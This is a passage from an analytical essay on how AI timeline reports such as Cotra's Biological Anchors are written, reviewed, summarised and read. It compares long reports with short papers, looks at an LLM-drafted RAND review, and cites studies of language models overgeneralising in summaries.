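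### One long report or a series of short papers

Muehlhauser makes the best case for longer reports. He argues in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* that one-off papers and blog posts of under 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding, though they may help with narrower questions. Even a good one can't go deep enough to persuade him or support later work. He learns more from projects that often take one to five years of full-time work, such as OpenAI's series of papers on scaling laws, which measure how AI models improve with more computation and data.

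His other example is Saif Khan's series of papers on semiconductor supply chains and possible government policies towards them. After five papers, Muehlhauser still couldn't tell whether Khan was making real progress. Around the eighth, about two years in, he could see that Khan had examined most of the important premises and objections, and that the case for a particular set of policies had held up.

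A commenter on his post thought Khan's series supported the opposite conclusion. Many of the early papers were short, and Khan published them before he had the whole picture. Others could then criticise each one, which helped him see which ideas were sound before deciding to write anything long. The commenter added that most research works this way, with a community gradually combining narrow papers.

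Muehlhauser conceded that small pieces can build on each other, but thought this almost never succeeds when different authors write them, because they lack the unwritten knowledge that one person or team carries over from earlier papers. He may well be right, but this supports keeping the same team and gives no reason to hold back the pieces until the end. Khan did what both sides recommend by staying with one subject for years and publishing as he went. His series is good evidence for the combination, but we can't tell from it which half mattered more. Muehlhauser's own list of worldview investigations includes Carlsmith's report, which is below his threshold at about 90 pages. Open Philanthropy still collected reviews of it, and many people built on its list of premises.

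Cotra's error about algorithmic progress partly supports both sides. She relied heavily on one short paper about an easy task, which was too weak to support her estimate, as Muehlhauser would predict. But correcting the error took only better measurements of that one quantity, not a long report on the whole question. If she had first published her estimate of algorithmic progress as a separate ten-page paper, specialists would have found it easier to notice and dispute.

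### Delay and thinner review

A long report also delays criticism and can be out of date when it appears. Suppose one person spends two years on a report while the time horizon of AI agents doubles every seven months, as it did between 2019 and 2025. By the end, the horizon will be about 11 times as long as when the author chose the questions. The author can revise the numbers, but may have organised the whole report around a problem that has become less important. The delay does less harm to a funder who can read internal drafts, as Karnofsky could, than to outsiders who have to wait for publication.

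Reviewers' time doesn't grow with the length of the report. Reports in the timeline series average 237 pages. If the explosive growth report was about that long, the economist who spent seven hours on it, including background reading, had less than two minutes per page, which is too little for most people to check a derivation.

Reviewers with limited time are less likely to catch a serious mistake in a longer report. Suppose a report has one badly wrong claim, and each of three reviewers has time to check 20 claims, picked at random. In a report with 40 claims, the chance that at least one reviewer checks the wrong one is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. In a report with 200 claims, it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Real reviewers don't pick at random, and probably concentrate on what they know best. Defensive writing does the most harm here, because it gives a machine learning expert ten pages of familiar theory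 to check, while no one is an obvious expert on the guess about horizon length.

Dividing the work into separate reports helps because economists can review the economics and neuroscientists can review the neuroscience. The author can also give each reviewer a short list of the claims that determine the answer. If the list has ten claims, every reviewer has time to check them all, including any that are wrong, however long the report is.

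### A broad report drafted by language models

Language models greatly reduce the work of writing a broad report, but people still need time to check it. RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting shows both effects. Sarma and colleagues worked on it between October and December 2025, covering how to combine forecasting methods, how reliable those methods are, how to act when experts disagree, and what research is missing. The lead researcher supplied outlines and the main ideas. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote drafts based on what they had learned in training.

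Over dozens of rounds, Sarma and colleagues checked the drafts against original sources, added recent publications and asked language models for revisions. They found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that didn't exist. Each co-author then separately went through every reference, partly with the help of language models. They accept responsibility for any remaining errors but are confident that none materially affects the conclusions.

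They say this method let a small team produce a more comprehensive and more rigorous synthesis more quickly. The speed and breadth are easy to see, because the report covers definitions, forecasting methods, the causes of disagreement, policy and research needs in about 65 pages. The claim about rigour is harder to accept without a comparison, and the treatment of AI Impacts' survey counts against it:

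| Term | Wording in the survey | Description by RAND |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Correct in the summary, but the chapter on methods has "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply; "Think feasibility, not adoption" | Requires economic deployment as well as capability |

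The wording about "most human professions" comes from Müller and Bostrom's older survey, not from an earlier round of AI Impacts' survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 round, already defines HLMI by "every task".

These mistakes change what the survey seems to show. A gap of 69 years would be unsurprising if HLMI only meant doing most jobs as well as a typical person, and full automation meant that employers had adopted machines for every job. Under the real definitions, the gap mainly shows that researchers give very different answers to nearly the same question. A labour ministry that relied on RAND's description could conclude that experts expect decades to pass between capable AI and its full effect on jobs, but respondents were never asked about that delay. Grace and colleagues suspected that some respondents had misread full automation as requiring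 adoption, so RAND's summary may repeat a mistake that helped to produce the gap.

The final check of references probably couldn't have caught this mistake, because the paper exists, the citation is correct, and the survey does give 2116 for full automation. Someone would have had to compare RAND's definitions with the questionnaire. The methods chapter has only about a page for surveys, which leaves little room for exact wording and encourages short paraphrases. People also make such mistakes without language models, as Armstrong and Sotala's misread column shows, so we can't conclude from this case that the models made the report less accurate. RAND's main advice, to prepare for a range of dates, doesn't depend on the definitions.

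A team that drafts faster can use the time it saves to write more pages or to check each page more carefully. Suppose a team has 600 hours, and each page takes eight hours to write and two to check. It can finish 60 pages. If a language model reduces the writing to one hour a page, the team can publish 200 pages with two hours of checking each, or 60 pages with nine. More checking seems better for a subject where readers can easily find more material but have trouble knowing what to trust.

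### Setting limits

The simplest way to keep a report's scope from growing is to set the question in advance. Systematic reviewers in medicine usually write down their question and search method before they begin, so that they can't later drift towards whatever is most interesting. Sarma and colleagues say that theirs is not a systematic review, partly because most of the relevant work is on blogs and forums rather than in indexed journals. An author can still set the question in advance without setting the search method. But a strict rule would have stopped Cotra from correcting her framing in early 2020. A better rule would allow changes and require the author to record what changed and why.

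In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, Muehlhauser advises authors to attack the main question directly and produce a number early, even though much of the support for it is missing. He also advises them to share rough drafts, limit polishing, and avoid "rabbit holes" that are unlikely to change the approximate answer. An early number also lets an author calculate the value of another month's work, because the author needs an estimated date to see which inputs change it.

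Muehlhauser gives examples in a guide to "reasoning transparency", which means making it easy for readers to see how far each claim should change their minds. While writing about treatments for insomnia, he could have spent one to three hours finding out whether one therapy was the most common in clinics. The answer wasn't central to the report, so he called the claim "plausible" and moved on. In another review he quotes, the author reports spending less than an hour on it and looking only for systematic reviews from one reliable source, so readers can decide whether that was enough.

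Transparency can make a report longer. Muehlhauser's most extreme example is a GiveWell charity review with 125 endnotes, and he thinks that level of detail would not be worth the effort for most analysts. Admitting a weakness also doesn't fix it. Nostalgebraist quoted Cotra's admission that her estimate of algorithmic progress was weak as a reason to trust her numbers less, but her published median still depended on that estimate.

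Time limits are harder to use well. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that an author can't simply guess at the start how long a project should take and stop then, because unplanned research is sometimes useful. A limit for each part of the report might work better than one for the whole. To continue past a limit, the author would have to explain how more work on that part could change the answer. That requirement would easily have allowed Cotra's six weeks on framing but not ten pages of machine learning theory.

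An author can use the same test to decide when to finish the whole report. Cotra described the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as "kind of the original question", and she eventually put it at 12–15%, compared with Karnofsky's 10% or more. If Open Philanthropy had only needed to know whether the chance was at least 10%, she could have stopped once her estimate was in that range and further research seemed unlikely to bring it below 10%. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress, for example, moves the median many years earlier, so it could only have raised the 2036 estimate further above 10%. Dividing a budget between causes may have required a more exact answer.

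## Whether long reports get read and used

Open Philanthropy's five main timeline reports total 355,000 words, which would take about 24 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Most people who have an opinion about them have presumably read a summary, or heard a date from someone who had. A long report's influence therefore depends on who reads it and on what other people include when they summarize it. The most detailed readership figures come from large public institutions, whose reports are on other subjects.

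### What a download count measures

Doemeland and Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, studied 1,611 World Bank policy reports from the fiscal years 2008 to 2012. They used web analytics software to count downloads of each one from the Bank's website. Nobody had downloaded 517 of them (32%). Only 13% had at least 250 downloads, and 25 reports had more than 1,000. Of the 1,201 reports they could look up in Google Scholar, 1,054 (88%) had no citations.

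After a World Bank blogger tweeted the finding about downloads, some tweets and news stories implied that most of the Bank's reports went unused. The World Bank's *Of report downloads and impact* replied that the study covered only technical and country-specific reports. The officials who commission these reports receive them directly, and staff email or print copies for others, so a report can be read without being downloaded. The Bank had also published some of the reports only because of its disclosure rules.

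That defence is good for a technical report written for one ministry, but weaker for the 49% of reports that were supposed to inform public debate, because downloads are a reasonable measure for those. The staff who led these projects nevertheless gave them an average of 0.83 out of 1 for achieving that aim, the highest score for any of the five possible aims.

Citations can miss the effect of reports meant to change government policy, but one can ask the governments. The Bank surveyed its clients about 210 projects and got 113 answers on whether the work had led to a change in policy, regulations or institutions; 77% of them were yes. But project leaders could choose the respondents, and clients who had ignored a report were probably less likely to reply. Even if none of the other 97 projects changed anything, the share would be 87 out of 210, or 41%.

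The United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025) found that nearly 65% of the Secretariat's 2024 reports had fewer than 2,000 downloads, while the top 5% had at least 5,500. Secretary-General António Guterres said that downloading a report doesn't necessarily mean reading it, according to NDTV's *UN Report Reveals That United Nations Reports Are Not Widely Read*. Whether 2,000 is low depends on the audience. That many downloads would have put a report among the 25 most popular in the World Bank study, and it is about ten for each of the UN's 193 member governments.

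A better measure of a timeline report's use would be

Σ *p*ᵢ × *b*ᵢ,

where *b*ᵢ is the money that reader *i* controls and *p*ᵢ is the chance that the report changes how they spend it. With invented numbers, a funder with $100 million and a 5% chance of redirecting it contributes $5 million to the total. Ten thousand members of the public with $1,000 each to give away, and a 1% chance of changing their minds, contribute $100,000. Open Philanthropy wanted its timeline research partly to divide its own budget, so one attentive reader could have justified the cost. The difficulty is that *p*ᵢ is much harder to observe than a download.

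In the World Bank study, more expensive reports and those covering several sectors had more downloads, so download counts also don't support the idea that breadth puts people off. The counts don't show how many people who downloaded a report read past the summary.

### Readable summaries and accurate ones

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) probably writes the most closely studied summaries of any long reports. Its sixth assessment has about 10,000 pages and eight million words, according to TIB's *AR6 Quantification*. The part that most people read is the "summary for policymakers", which government delegates and scientists approve line by line.

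Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, measured how easy these summaries are to read. They used the Flesch Reading Ease score, in which higher is easier:

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The IPCC's summaries from 1990 to 2014 averaged 20 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, compared with 50 for tabloid articles about them. The 2014 summary on reducing emissions scored lowest, at 6.7. Shorter sentences raise the score: a text with 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21 with 25-word sentences and 31 with 15-word sentences. Line-by-line approval made the text harder to read in five of the eight cases that Barkemeyer and colleagues could check, and these five were the sessions with the most political disagreement. In *Defogging Climate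 Change Communication*, a former IPCC author suggests that clear statements may disappear during review because they attract criticism.

Katharine Mach and colleagues were less critical. According to Carnegie Science, they found that the summaries were no harder to read than other science documents, including some that professional writers wrote for the public. They also found that the approval process generally made the summaries longer. The two studies disagree partly because they used different comparisons. A summary can be harder to read than a newspaper article and still suit an official with a technical adviser.

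Neither study's readability scores measure whether the summaries are faithful to the full reports. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports that Gabriel Chan, who worked on one of the summaries, called this an important missing piece of Mach's analysis. A more readable sentence can also be less accurate. "Transformative AI will come by 2052" gets a better Flesch score than "There is an even chance of transformative AI by 2052 if algorithms improve at the assumed rate", but only the second describes Cotra's forecast.

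### How Biological Anchors became a single date

Cotra's forecast became shorter in several steps:

| Version | What a reader gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report, 2020 | A full distribution, with 50% by 2052; medians of about 2040 and 2090 under other assumptions; the reasons for each input and its weaknesses | – |
| One row in Karnofsky's table, 2021 | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055, about 80% by 2100 | The other two medians, the weights on the anchors, the weak inputs |
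| Karnofsky's overall forecast | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, about two-thirds by 2100 | How much of the forecast comes from Cotra |
| Later shorthand | A median of about 2050 | Every other probability |

Most of the caveats disappeared in the first step, between the report and the table. A row with three probabilities is too short to include Cotra's admission that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress. The row is still a fair summary, because it shows that the forecast was spread over many decades, and Karnofsky linked it to the report and to longer posts.

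A short table can keep a caveat if its author thinks it matters enough. In the row on AI researchers' forecasts, Karnofsky mentions that slightly different wording led to "much later estimates", but he doesn't give the size of the difference, which was 77 years. He explains in a footnote that the survey was about human-level machine intelligence rather than transformative AI, and that he simplified by presenting one set of probabilities.

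The last step, which reduced three probabilities to one date, removed the number that Open Philanthropy had originally wanted, the chance of transformative AI by 2036. Cotra put that chance at about 15%. Another forecaster might be fairly sure that it will arrive in the 2040s or 2050s. If their forecast is a bell curve centred on 2052 with a standard deviation of seven years, it gives about a 1% chance by 2036. Both forecasts have a median of 2052, so someone who hears only that date can't tell whether to prepare for transformative AI by 2036.

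Readers also seem to have overlooked Cotra's warning that her draft didn't represent an institutional view, judging by the later dispute with Yudkowsky over what Open Philanthropy had believed.

### Summaries by language models

A busy reader can now ask a language model for a summary instead of waiting for someone like Karnofsky to write one. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 such summaries with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened the conclusions by dropping a quantity, changing the past tense to the present ("75% of patients improved" becoming "patients improve" does both), or turning a finding into a recommendation.

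They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2, then added six newer models in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of the summaries did, for five of the models:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
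|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

The percentages probably overstate the harm. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, advises caution about the conclusions and notes how specific the definition of overgeneralisation is. A change of tense counts as overgeneralisation even if no reader would draw a different conclusion from it, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. The loss of quantities was the most common of the three changes and is the most worrying for timelines. "Researchers' combined forecast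 gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 on one wording of the question" easily becomes "AI experts expect human-level AI by 2047".

All ten models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the test with 2026 models. The closest newer evidence is from a different task. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distorted or invented claims in 75 answers each. But they left out things the human experts had included, and the larger models left out slightly more than the smaller ones. This is encouraging about invented claims but much less so about caveats, since a summary can omit a caveat without containing a false sentence.

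Language models don't reliably make science much easier to read either. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, a model's rewrites of 651 surgical trial abstracts raised their Flesch readability scores by only two to three points, about the gain from shortening every sentence by two or three words. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short model-written summaries varied widely in length and could be harder to read than the original abstracts.

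### What the remedies keep

A layered report starts with a page of conclusions, followed by a longer summary and then the full argument. Readers lose nothing as long as they can trace a number on the first page to the reasons for it. This format is still uncommon in reports written for officials. *Assessing how information is packaged in rapid reviews for policy-makers* found that only 23% of quick research reviews had a layered format that decision-makers could easily scan, and that the main text took an average of 42 minutes to read.

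*Guidelines and recommendations for preparing policy briefs from research into policy-making* found recommended lengths for policy briefs ranging from one page to about 28. *Policymaker experiences with rapid response briefs to address health-system and technology questions* found that only one of the policymakers in Uganda had a serious problem with the brief's length, but all except one were frustrated that it contained no recommendations. These studies cover layout, advice and reader preferences, so they can't show whether layered reports lead to better decisions.

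Long reports also go out of date, which short updates can help with. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025. Two short "key updates" followed later that year, and a second edition in February 2026. If the time horizon of AI agents doubles every seven months, a published figure is too low by a factor of 3.3 after a year, but only 1.8 after six months. An update can replace the figure without repeating the argument. It works less well if the argument has changed, because someone who reads only the update won't know which of the old conclusions still hold. The United Nations review proposes much the same format, with a longer first report followed by shorter updates, dashboards or briefings.

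With a word limit, the author decides what to leave out, rather than a journalist or a language model. Open Philanthropy's suggested length for entries to its AI Worldviews Contest was 5,000 words, which takes about 20 minutes to read. An average report in its timeline series takes nearly five hours. In 5,000 words, Cotra could have spent about 1,000 on each of her four inputs, which is enough to explain where a number came from and how much to trust it, but not to derive the six anchors. But guidance alone may not make reports shorter. The average UN report is about a third longer than the UN's recommended maximum. A 2026 resolution on UN mandates, reproduced in Dodds (2026), *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review*, calls for templates whose length depends on the purpose of the report.

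Interactive models preserve the structure of an argument better than any summary does. A reader who doubts one of Cotra's inputs can change it and see a new date. One commenter did this and got 2030 instead of 2050, but he was unusually motivated. Someone with ten minutes may leave most inputs at their defaults, and the spreadsheet doesn't label which defaults are guesses. People who change one input at a time can also get misleading results, for example if they speed up algorithmic progress without raising its ceiling.

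Reasoning transparency, in Muehlhauser's sense, does supply those warnings. It asks authors to open with a summary that links to the details, mark which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support it has. The IPCC has similar guidelines on describing uncertainty, which Barkemeyer and colleagues credit with making its language clearer and less ambiguous. The warnings are most likely to survive if they are in the same sentence as the number, because anyone who shortens the sentence then has to delete them on purpose. For Biological Anchors, that sentence could have been "There is an even chance by about 2050, but 2040 or 2090 is defensible, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is weak."

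Even a short, clear report that states its weaknesses can be of little use to an official. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, and recommend conditional ones, which show, for example, how a timeline would change under different levels of investment. Cotra's model can be used to make such forecasts. In the simplified version, freezing spending on the largest training run at $1 billion from 2025 moves the date for the medium-horizon anchor from 2044 to about 2065. That difference of about 21 years could be more useful than either date to an official considering a limit on training runs.
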